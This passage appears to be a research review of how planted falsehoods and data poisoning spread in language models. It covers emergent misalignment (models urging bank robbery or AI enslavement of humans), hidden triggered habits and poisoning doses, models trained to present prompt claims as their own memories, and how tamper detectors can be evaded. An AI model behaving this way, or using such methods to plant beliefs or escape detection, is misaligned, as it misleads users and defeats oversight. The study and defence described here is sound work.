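Nutter and colleagues also reduced the drift by starting each PRISM-4 document with the tag used in *Believe It or Not*. The reality gap of the directly trained Qwen3-14B models averaged 60 points instead of 31, so the tag prevented about half of the drift. Belief in the invented company stayed at about 92%.

However, the tag weakened the habits. Their average strength fell by 13 points, mainly because the optimism habit almost disappeared. The other three weakened by 6 to 9 points.

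The tag seems to confine the drift to one kind of text without removing it from the weights. When the researchers multiplied the weight changes by 1.5, the habits became stronger again and the average gap fell to 19 points, lower than it was without the tag at normal strength. Perhaps the model had learned to treat unfamiliar things as real in tagged documents, and amplifying the weight changes made it do the same when answering ordinary questions.

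The results with grafting and tags suggest that the way the model was trained is a major cause of the drift, but the documents' falsehood may still contribute. Neither method removed the drift completely, and both left the documents as false as before. A matched control would train the same finished model on similar documents about real but obscure companies. The researchers' controls varied the tags and training settings instead.

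### Correct mathematics also blurs true and false

A small probe study planted three egregiously false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3 models with 3 billion and 8 billion weights. The facts came from earlier work on synthetic document fine-tuning. They described wrong ways to bake cakes, a dwarf planet discovered in 2024, and calculations whose results depend on where you are. The study also included training on texts that weren't false.

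The study used a linear probe whose weights are the average activations for true statements minus the average for false ones, w = μ_T − μ_F. These are the average scores that the 8-billion-weight model gave to a separate set of plainly true and false statements:

| Training text | True statements | False statements |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| False baking advice | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| False dwarf planet | 0.76 | 0.03 |
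| Mathematics depends on place | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| Neutral dialogue | 0.91 | 0.04 |
| Truthful conversations | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Correct mathematics | 0.80 | 0.05 |

Training on the false facts narrowed the difference between true and false statements by 0.15 on average. Training on correct mathematics narrowed it by 0.13, more than the false baking advice did. Neutral dialogue and truthful conversations left it unchanged. These two controls were both conversations, while the false facts came in documents such as news articles and recipes, so the kind of text may matter as much as its truth. Fitting a new probe after training did not remove the effect, so an outdated probe can't fully explain it.

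The scores of true statements fell in the larger model, while those of false statements rose in the smaller one, from 0.08 to between 0.14 and 0.18. Nutter and colleagues' probes on Qwen3-14B showed a pattern like the larger model's. After training on the hidden habits, the score for statements that real things exist fell from 76% to 60%, while the score for made-up things rose only from 45% to 50%. The gap also narrowed when the same model answered in words, but almost entirely because its belief in made-up things increased.

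The gap between a probe's scores for true and false statements can narrow without the model losing the distinction altogether. After Qwen3-14B was trained on the animal-welfare habit, the probe still scored the true statement above the false one in 98% of pairs of ordinary statements.

The Llama study also tested whether the planted facts affected related beliefs. For each fact, it used 20 statements that the fact would make more likely. If astronomers had found a new dwarf planet, for example, schools would be more likely to have updated their science lessons. The table shows the average change in the probe's score:

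| Planted fact | 3 billion: fact | 3 billion: consequences | 8 billion: fact | 8 billion: consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baking advice | +0.53 | +0.27 | +0.38 | −0.02 |
| Dwarf planet | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.09 | −0.06 |
| Mathematics depends on place | +0.21 | +0.10 | +0.54 | +0.16 |

The smaller model's scores for the consequences rose for all three facts, but its scores for unrelated statements shifted too. In the larger model, scores for unrelated statements were more stable, but scores for the consequences rose for only one of the facts. The dwarf planet is a poor test because both models already gave it a high score before training. The baking advice is a better one. After training, the larger model rated the advice much more likely to be true, but the scores for its consequences hardly moved, so the change seems not to have spread.

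## Wrong answers in the training data, from medicine to general conduct

Falsehoods can also make up a tiny share of a model's ordinary training text. Researchers call it data poisoning when someone adds them on purpose. Alber and colleagues at New York University studied data poisoning in medicine in a January 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper.

The researchers used the Pile, a large public collection of training text, and picked 60 topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. In copies of the collection, they replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant text in one of these fields with false articles written by GPT-3.5. Models trained on the altered copies gave more false information about the targeted topics, TechSpot reports. These models also gave more harmful answers on medical topics that the false articles did not cover. This is disorderly spread, because a false claim about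 a drug does not imply anything about brain surgery.

Alber and colleagues then reduced the poisoned share of the training data to 0.001%, and over 7% of the model's answers still contained incorrect information, according to TechSpot. Models make medical errors without any poisoning, so the increase in errors is more informative than the total. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, reports a 4.8% increase in harmful answers. For a model trained on two trillion tokens, even 0.001% is 20 million tokens, as much text as Slocum and colleagues used to plant a single fact.

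The poisoned models did as well as the control models on all five medical benchmarks, but a program that checked answers against an outside source caught most of the errors. It picked out medical terms in an answer and compared the claims with a knowledge graph, a database of established relations between drugs, diseases and treatments. The program caught 91.9% of the harmful content, according to NYU Langone, and its precision was 81.3%, according to the review. At those rates, it would catch 919 of every 1,000 harmful passages and wrongly flag about 211 harmless ones.

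The false articles were also harmful, so the models may have learned a general habit of giving bad medical advice as well as the particular falsehoods. Experiments on a model's conduct make this more plausible.

### From insecure code to bad advice

Early in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues at the nonprofit Truthful AI fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code containing a security hole. Nothing in the data labelled the code as insecure. The model then began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. When asked for its philosophical thoughts, it wrote that AIs should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment.

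Mew's *AIs behaving badly* reports that the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. Its behavior elsewhere changed less. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that the model gave malicious answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did.

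*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes two controls that narrowed down the cause. Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on insecure code requested for an educational purpose. The second control suggests that the effect depends on what the code reveals about whoever supplies it. But a request for insecure code also makes insecure code easier to predict, so surprise could explain the difference too.

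In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested false statements directly, rather than insecure code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. Each question had a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. GPT-4o became misaligned after training on the wrong answers in any of the fields, but not after training on the correct ones. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank.

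Subtly wrong answers did slightly more harm than obvious ones, many of which were cartoonish, such as advice never to see a doctor. If surprise drove the effect, the cartoonish answers should have done more. (The comparison isn't quite fair, because they also made models give absurd answers, which the researchers did not count as misaligned.)

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison in four open models, with 5,400 training examples per field. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers to eight unrelated questions.

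| Model | Good advice (highest of three fields) | Bad medical advice | Bad legal advice | Bad security advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4 | 22.9 | 23.8 | 27.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.4 | 20.7 | 21.3 | 26.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4 | 27.5 | 16.7 | 18.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0 | 35.0 | 25.4 | 27.1 |

In this matched control, the training procedure and the subject were the same on both sides, so the content of the answers made the difference. Most of the experiments on edited weights suggested that the procedure was responsible instead. The table doesn't show whether the answers had this effect because they were wrong or because they were harmful, since bad medical advice is both. Wrong answers to mathematics questions seldom hurt anyone, but OpenAI found that training on them still caused misalignment, which suggests that the answers don't have to be harmful.

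### What kind of speaker gives such answers?

The leading explanation is that the model learns what sort of character to play. Its original training text came from many kinds of speaker, including doctors, comedians and villains, and predicting that text well required learning how each of them talks. Fine-tuning on bad advice reinforces any change that makes bad advice more likely. Strengthening a malicious character makes it more likely across thousands of examples at once, and also makes the character's other habits more likely.

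An idealised reasoner would need only a few wrong answers to conclude that a speaker is probably malicious. Suppose the odds of malice start at 1 to 1,000, and a malicious speaker is 50 times as likely as a careful one to give a wrong answer. One wrong answer moves the odds to 1 to 20, a second to 2.5 to 1, and a third to 125 to 1. Fine-tuning doesn't do this calculation and needs many more examples, but it can push a model in the same direction.

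This is very different from explosion. Nothing about robbing banks follows from a false claim about brakes, and the guess about the speaker could easily be wrong, since a well-meaning but ignorant mechanic would give the same bad advice. The change is also specifically toward bad advice, whereas a model that inferred everything from a contradiction would recommend and condemn the robbery equally.

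Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into many features that each tend to respond to one kind of text. Ten features most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, and several others respond to sarcasm. Adding the strongest feature to the original model's activations made that model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations made them behave better.

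The same method worked in the open models. In Gemma 3 27B, a single feature that responds to requests for an "uncensored" or "evil" assistant produced 62% misaligned answers, nearly twice the rate that bad medical advice had produced. Only a fifth of the features that Vetter and colleagues selected had a clear effect, but features picked at random had almost none. These tests show that a villainous character is enough to cause the bad conduct, but the wrong answers could also have caused it in other ways. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes a second group of features that protect against misalignment when strengthened, so losing the usual assistant character may also contribute to the bad conduct.

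The speed of the repair also fits this explanation. About 120 examples of secure code reduced the misaligned GPT-4o's rate of misalignment to 0.1% on OpenAI's test, and a similar number of correct health answers reduced it to 0.5%. The health answers didn't correct any of the insecure code, but they did show the model a careful speaker.

*Behavioral Couplings* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-controlled test, which used characters invented by the researchers. One of them, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and also discourages people from having human friends. The researchers trained models on 1,000 documents about Ducky mixed with ordinary web text, then on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only the rubber-duck style. The models began urging users to let their friendships lapse. Across three such characters and two models, the habit missing from the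 questions and answers appeared in 23% to 93% of the models' answers.

After training on the documents alone, the rate was 0%, and the second stage had no such effect on models that had not seen the documents. When Hahm and colleagues taught Qwen3.5-9B a similar style that did not belong to the character, the hidden habit appeared in at most 10% of answers, compared with 49% or more for the character's own style. The effect also carried across two characters. Some documents described a second character who shared Ducky's dislike of friendships and recommended whisky. After training on the rubber-duck style, the model recommended whisky in 64% of answers, although no document had mentioned both that style and whisky.

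Here the spread does follow what the model has learned, from a style to a character and then to the character's other habits. But these links are associations rather than logical steps, since talking like a rubber duck is not a reason to recommend whisky.

Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful features, and found stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written texts did not reliably cause misalignment, which complicates the account. Fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did change the models' conduct. This may be because a story about a villain describes somebody else, while an answer to a user shows the model how it should talk. The phrasing of the machine-written text could also be responsible, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these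 explanations.

### How many wrong answers does it take?

Wang and colleagues kept the training set at 6,000 examples and varied the share that was wrong. Mild misalignment appeared when about 1,500 health advice examples (25%) or 4,500 code examples (75%) were wrong. The strongest harmful feature was already more active at 5%, when the model's answers still looked normal.

Fewer wrong answers are enough when no correct ones are mixed in. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers were misaligned. Training on a random 5% of the advice, or 295 examples, had at least as large an effect. Training on a random 1%, or 59 examples, had little effect, but it updated the weights only four times.

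The choice of examples mattered a great deal. Paulo and colleagues estimated each example's influence by comparing its gradient with the gradient of misaligned answers. One selection of 5% of the examples produced a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while another produced only 20%. When they repeated the most influential 1%, about 59 wrong answers, until the model had received the full number of updates, most of the effect came back. Repeating the least influential 1% as often barely raised the rate.

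Nobody seems to have produced emergent misalignment by showing a model one wrong answer once. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues often found more misaligned answers after teaching a model one false outcome of one event, but they used a whole dataset to teach it. Training on one odd text for a few dozen steps can make a word from that text appear in unrelated answers, which is a much smaller change than becoming malicious.

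### Clean data can hide the effect or strengthen it

Real training sets are mostly good data, which sometimes appears to dilute the effect of a few bad examples. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), half of the training data for six models was harmful advice or encouragement of dangerous sports, and the other half was ordinary chat. Only one of the six became significantly misaligned, at a rate of 18%.

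But a low rate of misaligned answers to ordinary questions can hide misalignment that other prompts reveal. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and good chat data. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembles the coding examples, the rate was 25%. With such prompts, it was still 22% when only a fifth of the examples were insecure. The good data had made the misalignment depend on whether the prompt resembled the coding examples. Later training on up to 10,000 good conversations left some of this hidden misalignment in place, so the quick repair that Wang and colleagues saw may have been less complete than it looked.

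Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues reported in *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026) that adding clean data can make poisoned data work when it has almost no effect alone. They told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the normal model had written for other users, the copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. Training longer on the 5,000 lists alone, to match the number of steps, had no effect.

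Misalignment followed the same pattern on a smaller scale. The poisoned training data were answers that cheat on a stated test, given under a system prompt that told the model to care only about passing. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B, after training on them, gave misaligned answers to other questions under the same prompt.

| Training data | Misaligned answers (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 4.3 |
| Cheating answers only | 6.7 |
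| 20% cheating answers, 80% clean answers to similar tasks | 15.7 |
| 20% cheating answers, 80% mathematics problems | 6.0 |

With an ordinary assistant prompt, the rate for the model in the third row was 4.5%, so a normal test would have found nothing.

Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation based on a simple regression. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael and the number task always occur together, so training can attach the German habit to either. Attaching it to the task takes a smaller change, and since nobody sets the number task in ordinary conversation, the habit never shows. The clean lists contain the task without the habit. That leaves the name. In their model, the share of the habit that appears when Michael asks an ordinary question is

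L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)),

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data of exactly the same kind. The constants a and c set how strongly training resists attaching the habit to the task and to the name. With their illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give L = 0.03. Adding 10,000 matching clean lists gives 0.69. With only 100 poisoned lists, even 100,000 clean ones give just 0.06, so the formula also implies a minimum dose. In the experiment, Qwen3-8B needed about 500.

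The formula doesn't account for every result. Enough poisoned data can work without any clean data, as 50,000 lists did in the smaller model Gemma-3-4b. The tests also used small models and mostly one name. Other work has found that clean data weakens the effect of poisoned data or makes no difference. Clarke and colleagues cite a study by Souly and others in which about 250 poisoned documents created a hidden behaviour in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, regardless of how much clean text surrounded them.

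Clean examples removed these models' misbehaviour on ordinary questions in one study and brought out a dormant habit in the other. Logical consequence works differently, because once a set of premises entails everything, further true premises can't add or remove conclusions.

### Side effects without any falsehood

Like the number lists, much of the other data that changes a model's conduct is not false. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) searched for such data automatically. Their program wrote, rewrote or filtered training sets of about 150 questions and answers, fine-tuned a model with 1.7 billion weights on each, and kept the 6,575 sets that raised one of eight unrelated behaviours, such as resisting shutdown. A model trained on one of these sets, which contains everyday questions with ordinary-looking answers, apologises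 repeatedly when criticised.

Machine-learning researchers who read a sample of these sets correctly identified a behaviour the data would cause in 63% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing and 86% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the sets (72%) had the same side effect in all five of the other models tested. Ye and colleagues also cite a case from outside the laboratory, in which Anthropic found that a set of business-skills data used to train Claude Opus 4.7 had made the model more dishonest.

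The program searched for these sets, so we can't tell from their number how common they are in ordinary training data. Many of the effects were modest, and some disappeared when the researchers trained the model again. Still, they weaken any inference from a change in unrelated answers to a falsehood in the training data, because 150 harmless-looking examples can produce such a change too.

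## A contradiction placed in the prompt

Editing and fine-tuning change a model's weights, which can harm unrelated answers even when the new fact is true. A false statement in the prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so any harm must come from how the model processes the text in its context. The model still stores the true fact, and the false statement no longer affects it once the conversation ends.

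The contradiction can sit in three places:

| Where the conflict lies | Example |
|---|---|
| Between the prompt and the model's knowledge | A document states that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995 |
| Within the prompt | "If A then B. If B then C. A holds. B is false. Is C true?" |
| Within the model's own written reasoning | Someone changes "17 × 6 = 102" to "17 × 6 = 112" and lets the model continue |

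In each case, the model can follow the false statement, reject it, point out the conflict, or return to the truth without comment.

### A document against the model's knowledge

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu et al., 2023) tested GPT-4 and other models of the time on familiar tasks with altered rules, such as addition in base 9, where 5 + 6 = 12. The models got some of these right but did much worse than with the usual rules. They had to work from an unusual premise, and patterns learned from ordinary arithmetic interfered.

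Recent models often have the opposite problem, adopting a false premise that the user doesn't know is false. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open models. They picked 86 exam questions in health, psychology and economics that every model could answer reliably. A language model then wrote documents arguing for a plausible wrong answer to each question.

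When the models answered the questions with such a document in the prompt, they chose its wrong answer most of the time. They mentioned the conflict in only about a third of responses, a figure that includes two older sets of questions. When they failed, they most often adopted the falsehood without mentioning the conflict. When they mentioned the conflict, they usually kept the right answer, though Gemini and Qwen sometimes pointed it out and followed the document anyway. Gemini and the two open models also noted the conflict more often in their reasoning than in the answer itself. Many chat services hide the reasoning, so users could miss it.

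Luo and colleagues then asked for practical work based on the documents, such as drafting an official leaflet. Sonnet 5 refused more often than the other models, while GPT-5.4 usually did the task and corrected the claim. The models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. They flagged far fewer of the control documents, which supported the correct answers, so they were mostly reacting to the falsehoods and not to the format.

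The more surprising a keyword is in training, the more it later appears in unrelated answers. But a surprising claim in a prompt is easier for the model to notice, so the falsehoods it misses are the plausible ones.

### One instruction can bring the old answer back

Whether a model follows a false sentence depends heavily on what the user asks for. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put a false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film, before each of 100 factual questions. One version of the prompt told the model to use only the document containing the false sentence. The other told it to use its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

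| Model | Told to use the document (%) | Told to use its own knowledge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100 | 51 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 100 | 71 |

The false sentence was the same in both versions, so reading it did not erase the stored answer. In a larger test with 450 questions and no instruction about which source to trust, the models followed the false sentence 85% to 99% of the time. By contrast, a warning had almost no effect on most facts that Slocum and colleagues planted through documents.

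These percentages probably overstate how often the false sentence replaced a correct answer. Without any document, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the 450 questions correctly, so the false sentence often replaced an answer that was already wrong. The models also gave the false answer less often when the subject was well known. When told to use its own knowledge, Llama 4 gave the false answer to 56% of the questions about obscure subjects and 27% of those about famous ones.

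Neither experiment shows whether a false statement harms unrelated answers later in the same conversation. Luo and colleagues made a single request each time, and Jeripity Venkata started a new conversation for each question. Testing this would need a matched control, because any extra text can affect a model's answers. Jeripity Venkata cites a 2024 study by Cheng and others in which a passage placed before a question made six models disregard their original answer in over 60% of cases, even when the passage was irrelevant.

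### Premises that contradict each other

Islam and colleagues tested contradictions that lie entirely within the prompt. Their prompts contained a chain of five rules, from "if A then B" to "if E then F", with random names in place of the letters. The prompts also included the statements that A is true and C is false, along with some irrelevant rules. The model had to say whether F was true, false or indeterminate, and the researchers counted "indeterminate" as correct.

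The 16 models tested were all open, and none was among the strongest available. The seven without special training in reasoning almost never answered "indeterminate" and usually followed the chain and answered "true". The nine reasoning models answered "indeterminate" in between 7.5% and 72.5% of trials. Most of the 16 models could follow a consistent chain of 128 rules almost without error, so length was not the difficulty.

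The position of the contradiction also mattered, but its effect differed between models. One small DeepSeek model answered "indeterminate" in 90% of trials when the statement that C is false came last, and in 55% when it came first. Two larger reasoning models did better when the statement came first. With only 20 trials for each position, the differences for individual models are uncertain.

Counting "indeterminate" as correct fits how people usually reason. *RULEBREAKERS* (2024) makes a similar choice for premises that conflict with common knowledge. For example, one premise implies that if a woman caught a bird, she did not catch a goose, and another states that she caught a goose. The right response is that nothing follows, since people who notice an inconsistency don't normally conclude that everything follows from it.

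But "true" is a reasonable answer to the question about F. The prompt has no instructions for handling conflicting premises. If we drop the statement that C is false, the remaining premises are consistent and prove F. No consistent part of the premises proves that F is false. So "true" is also the answer under a paraconsistent logic that draws conclusions from consistent parts of the premises. A model that gives this answer may have overlooked the contradiction, but it hasn't used it to derive an arbitrary conclusion.

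A reader can also look for a missing circumstance that makes both statements true. Someone may hate coffee and still buy it every day because she fetches it for her colleagues. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2026), in *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs*, asked 13 models to write such explanations for 195 pairs of sentences. An explanation succeeded if it was consistent with the first sentence and made the second likely. Gemma 4 31B, one of the 13 models, judged all the explanations, including its own. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded for about 63% of the pairs. The contradictions were mild, and for many of the pairs, some human readers saw no contradiction. If two statements are strictly P and not-P, no added circumstance can make both true.

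### Would a model accept an arbitrary conclusion?

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a language model given P and not-P will accept that an unrelated Q follows. The prompts used by Islam and colleagues could test this with a small change. If one of the irrelevant rules is "if M then N", and nothing in the prompt supports M, the tester could ask whether N is true. The matched control would be the same prompt without the statement that C is false. A model that answered "true" only when the premises conflicted would show something like explosion.

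Ozeki, Ando and colleagues came closest in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026). They asked models whether one statement follows from another, including cases where classical logic and everyday judgement disagree. One example starts from the fact that 2 + 2 is not 5 and concludes that if 2 + 2 is 5, there is a blue car outside. Most people would reject this inference, but it is valid in classical logic, where "if A then B" means only that A is false or B is true.

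This inference leads to explosion by a slightly different route from the four-line proof:

1. Not-A (given)
2. If A then B (from 1)
3. A (given)
4. B (from 2 and 3)

Four open reasoning models answered "no" to the step from line 1 to line 2 only 1.3% of the time. They rarely answered "undetermined" to any question, so they must usually have accepted the step. They accepted the step from lines 2 and 3 to line 4 every time. They also usually accepted that a duty to tell the truth implies a duty to tell the truth or lie, which resembles the "or" step in the proof. So they mostly accepted the individual steps that lead to explosion, though nobody asked them to combine the steps.

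Judging an inference valid is different from drawing its conclusion. Like Sgaravatti's physicists, a model could label all these steps valid and still not infer everything from a contradiction.

A model's answer also depends on how the question is asked. Across all the cases where logic and everyday judgement disagree, gpt-oss-120b gave the textbook answer 84% of the time by default, but only 48% of the time when Ozeki and colleagues asked for an everyday interpretation. Models without special training in reasoning were also more likely to reject the blue-car inference, answering "no" 40% of the time when they reasoned step by step. The reasoning models therefore seem to have learned to accept this inference in logic exercises, which needn't affect how they answer ordinary questions.

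### An error in the model's own reasoning

Suppose a model is counting the eggs in 17 boxes of six, plus eight loose ones. It writes 17 × 6 = 102, and someone changes the 102 to 112 before the model continues. If the model carries the error forward, it will answer 120. It might instead stop and correct the product. Or it might make a silent repair, giving the right total, 110, while leaving the 112 uncorrected.

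Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, inserted mistakes like this into a model's written reasoning and let the model continue from there. The share of final answers that changed varied widely between tasks. An unchanged answer is hard to interpret, because the model may have corrected the mistake or may never have relied on the written steps. Current reasoning models write much longer reasoning and often recheck it, so these results may not apply to them.

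An error in the model's own text could be harder to correct than the same error in a document. In one of Jeripity Venkata's tests, the user's message restated the model's earlier answer and then presented a false one. GPT-5.5 switched to the false answer 98% of the time. When the earlier answer appeared as the model's own previous turn, GPT-5.5 switched 84% of the time. This suggests that GPT-5.5 gave more weight to its own words than to a quotation of them. However, the second version also included a statement that a new source disagreed, which may have made the model less likely to switch, and the change had little effect on Gemini or Llama 4.

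Sutradhar and Roger found that it can also be hard to get a false conclusion into a model's reasoning. As part of their work on planted beliefs, they asked a model to write a confident derivation of an arbitrary wrong answer. Only 3% of the attempts were usable, because the model kept solving the problem correctly. With a stronger model, still only 6% were usable, because it also solved the problem correctly and then contradicted itself. In these self-contradictory attempts, the falsehood affected the end of the text but not the steps before it. When an error is inserted partway through, by contrast, the later steps may depend on it.

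### How naming the source keeps a claim contained

Most of Sutradhar and Roger's experiments concern false facts in the prompt. In one small test, the original Qwen3-8B acted on such a fact in 30% of its responses. It named the prompt as the fact's source in about three-quarters of those, leaving 8% of all responses in which it used the fact without naming the source.

Attributing the 1995 date to the prompt removes the contradiction. "Apple was founded in 1976" and "the prompt contains the claim that Apple was founded in 1995" are both true, whereas the first statement would contradict a plain "Apple was founded in 1995". The proof of explosion needs both P and not-P, and it would then have only not-P and a statement about the prompt.

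The model can still reason from the claim. It can say that, on the prompt's account, Apple would turn 31 in 2026. As long as it keeps that attribution, the consequences stay attached to the prompt, much as *Qiana* keeps Romeo's beliefs about Juliet separate from the main theory. If the model drops the attribution, the false date becomes an ordinary premise that it can combine with everything else it knows.

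Older models often lost track of who had made a claim. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 models with statements such as "I believe that cracking your knuckles will give you arthritis" and asked whether the speaker believed this. The correct answer is yes, whether or not the belief is true. When the belief was false, the models answered correctly about 54% of the time if it was the user's and 81% if it was somebody else's.

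### Training a model to drop the attribution

Sutradhar and Roger tried to make a model treat any fact in its prompt as its own knowledge. For each of many false facts, they placed the fact in a special tag, followed it with a document that assumed the fact was true, and trained the model to predict the document. They also trained it on ordinary conversations in which the tag was empty or held an irrelevant fact, so that it would learn to leave irrelevant facts out of its answers.

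They then put new false facts in the tag, which the model had not seen in training. An answer counted as belief only if it followed the fact and neither the answer nor the model's reasoning mentioned the prompt or the tag. On simple questions, the belief rate rose from 0.09 for the original Qwen3-8B to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. The new facts came from the same generator as the training facts, which probably made them easier. On 50 false facts from two public collections, the rate was about 0.6 after training on 4,000 facts.

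The trained models presented the false facts as things they remembered. Given the false claim about Apple, one model wrote in its reasoning that it remembered the company being founded in 1995, and calculated the company's age from that date. When a user pointed out that Apple's own history gives 1976 and Cupertino, another model attributed the confusion to a 2006 rebranding that never happened. It reconciled the two accounts by adding another falsehood, so a false claim without its source can lead a model to make other false claims.

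The larger Qwen3.6-27B behaved differently. After training on 1,000 or more facts, it followed new false facts about 90% of the time, but at most 20% of its responses did so without naming the prompt as the source. So a model can learn to go along with a false statement while still attributing it to its source. Because the experiments included only one model of this size, it is unclear whether size or something else about the model caused the difference.

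### Reading disbelief from the activations

An answer that doesn't mention the prompt could still come from a model that represents the fact as false. To check this, Sutradhar and Roger used the Jacobian lens, a method for finding out which words a model's activations point towards before it produces any output. For each layer l, the lens has a matrix J that estimates how the activations h in that layer affect the final layer. The method computes

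scores = U · norm(J h),

where norm rescales the numbers as the model normally does before its output, and U is the matrix that turns final activations into a score for every token. The researchers looked at the ten highest-scoring tokens and counted words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken", in English and Chinese. If two of the ten were such words in one layer and none in another, the average would be 1.

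These are the averages over the middle layers of Qwen3-8B just after it had read the tag:

| Model | False fact in the tag | True fact in the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.534 | 0.007 |
| Trained on documents about this false fact | 0.006 | – |
| Trained on documents about a different false fact | 0.324 | – |
| Trained to accept facts in the tag | 0.013 | 0.010 |

In the last model, the sign of disbelief had almost disappeared, although the model had never seen these facts in training. Its activations after a false fact looked like those after a true one. Fitting a new lens to each trained model gave the same result, so the change was not just a mismatch between the old lens and the new activations. The last model also kept to the false fact after two rebuttals in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model.

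The result depended partly on the tag. When the researchers put plainly false statements in the system prompt without the tag, the trained models scored between 0.31 and 0.34, compared with 1.74 for the original model. When the statements were inside the tag, the trained models scored almost zero. So training weakened the signal in both cases but nearly removed it only inside the tag, where the models had been trained to accept statements as fact.

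A missing signal is also weaker evidence of belief than it may seem. Among the facts given to the trained model, the lens score did not predict which ones the model would defend against rebuttals. After the researchers added reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for following the fact without mentioning the tag, the model was less likely to defend the facts with higher scores. But such a reward can teach a model to hide a claim's source without making it believe the claim more firmly, as Sutradhar and Roger warn.

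## What spread or its absence gives a tamper detector

Random questions usually miss a single planted fact, because most such facts change no other answers or only related ones. If one planted contradiction made a model generally incoherent, a few random questions would expose any tampered model. If it caused literal explosion, the model would affirm both a statement and its denial, so asking about any such pair would be enough.

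### How many questions would it take?

Suppose a planted fact changes a share f of all the answers a tester might ask for. The probability that n random questions include at least one changed answer is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If an edit changes 20 answers in a million, 1,000 random questions have a 2% chance of including one of them. The tester would need about 150,000 questions for a 95% chance, and would still have to recognise the changed answer as wrong.

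Disorderly spread is much easier to find. After training on documents about one invented company, a model may treat half of all invented things as real. Asking it about five invented things then gives a 1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97% chance of exposing the spread.

Untampered models also sometimes label invented things as real. If an untampered model does so 6% of the time, it has a 27% chance of making at least one such mistake in five questions. A better test uses ten questions and flags any model that makes three or more mistakes. It catches about 95% of models that are wrong half the time and flags only 2% of untampered ones.

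A careful tamperer could get past this test. In experiments by Nutter and colleagues, Qwen3-14B's average belief in made-up things was 59% after direct training, 23% after grafting, and 10% after grafting with tagged documents. If we treat these scores as error rates, the ten-question test would catch 41% of the grafted models and 7% of those grafted with tags. A direct edit to one fact may cause no drift.

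Standard tests are no substitute, since locality missed a collapsed model and poisoned medical models did as well as clean ones on benchmarks.

A tester could instead check facts one at a time, but then false alarms become the problem. Suppose a detector catches 95% of edited facts and wrongly flags 5% of unedited ones. If one fact in 10,000 is edited, the detector will probably find it but will also raise about 500 false alarms. Keeping only the facts that a second detector with the same error rates also flags would cut the false alarms to about 25, if the two detectors' mistakes were independent. However, detectors that rely on the same signal will tend to make the same mistakes.

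### Classifiers for edited facts

Clemente and colleagues' classifier sorts statements before training, so it can't help someone who downloads a finished model. Youssef and colleagues (2024), in *Has this Fact been Edited?*, built a classifier that takes a fact from the model's output and predicts whether it comes from the original training or a later edit. Its inputs are the activations at the end of the prompt and the probabilities of the 1,000 most likely next tokens. They trained it on only 126 facts, half of them edited.

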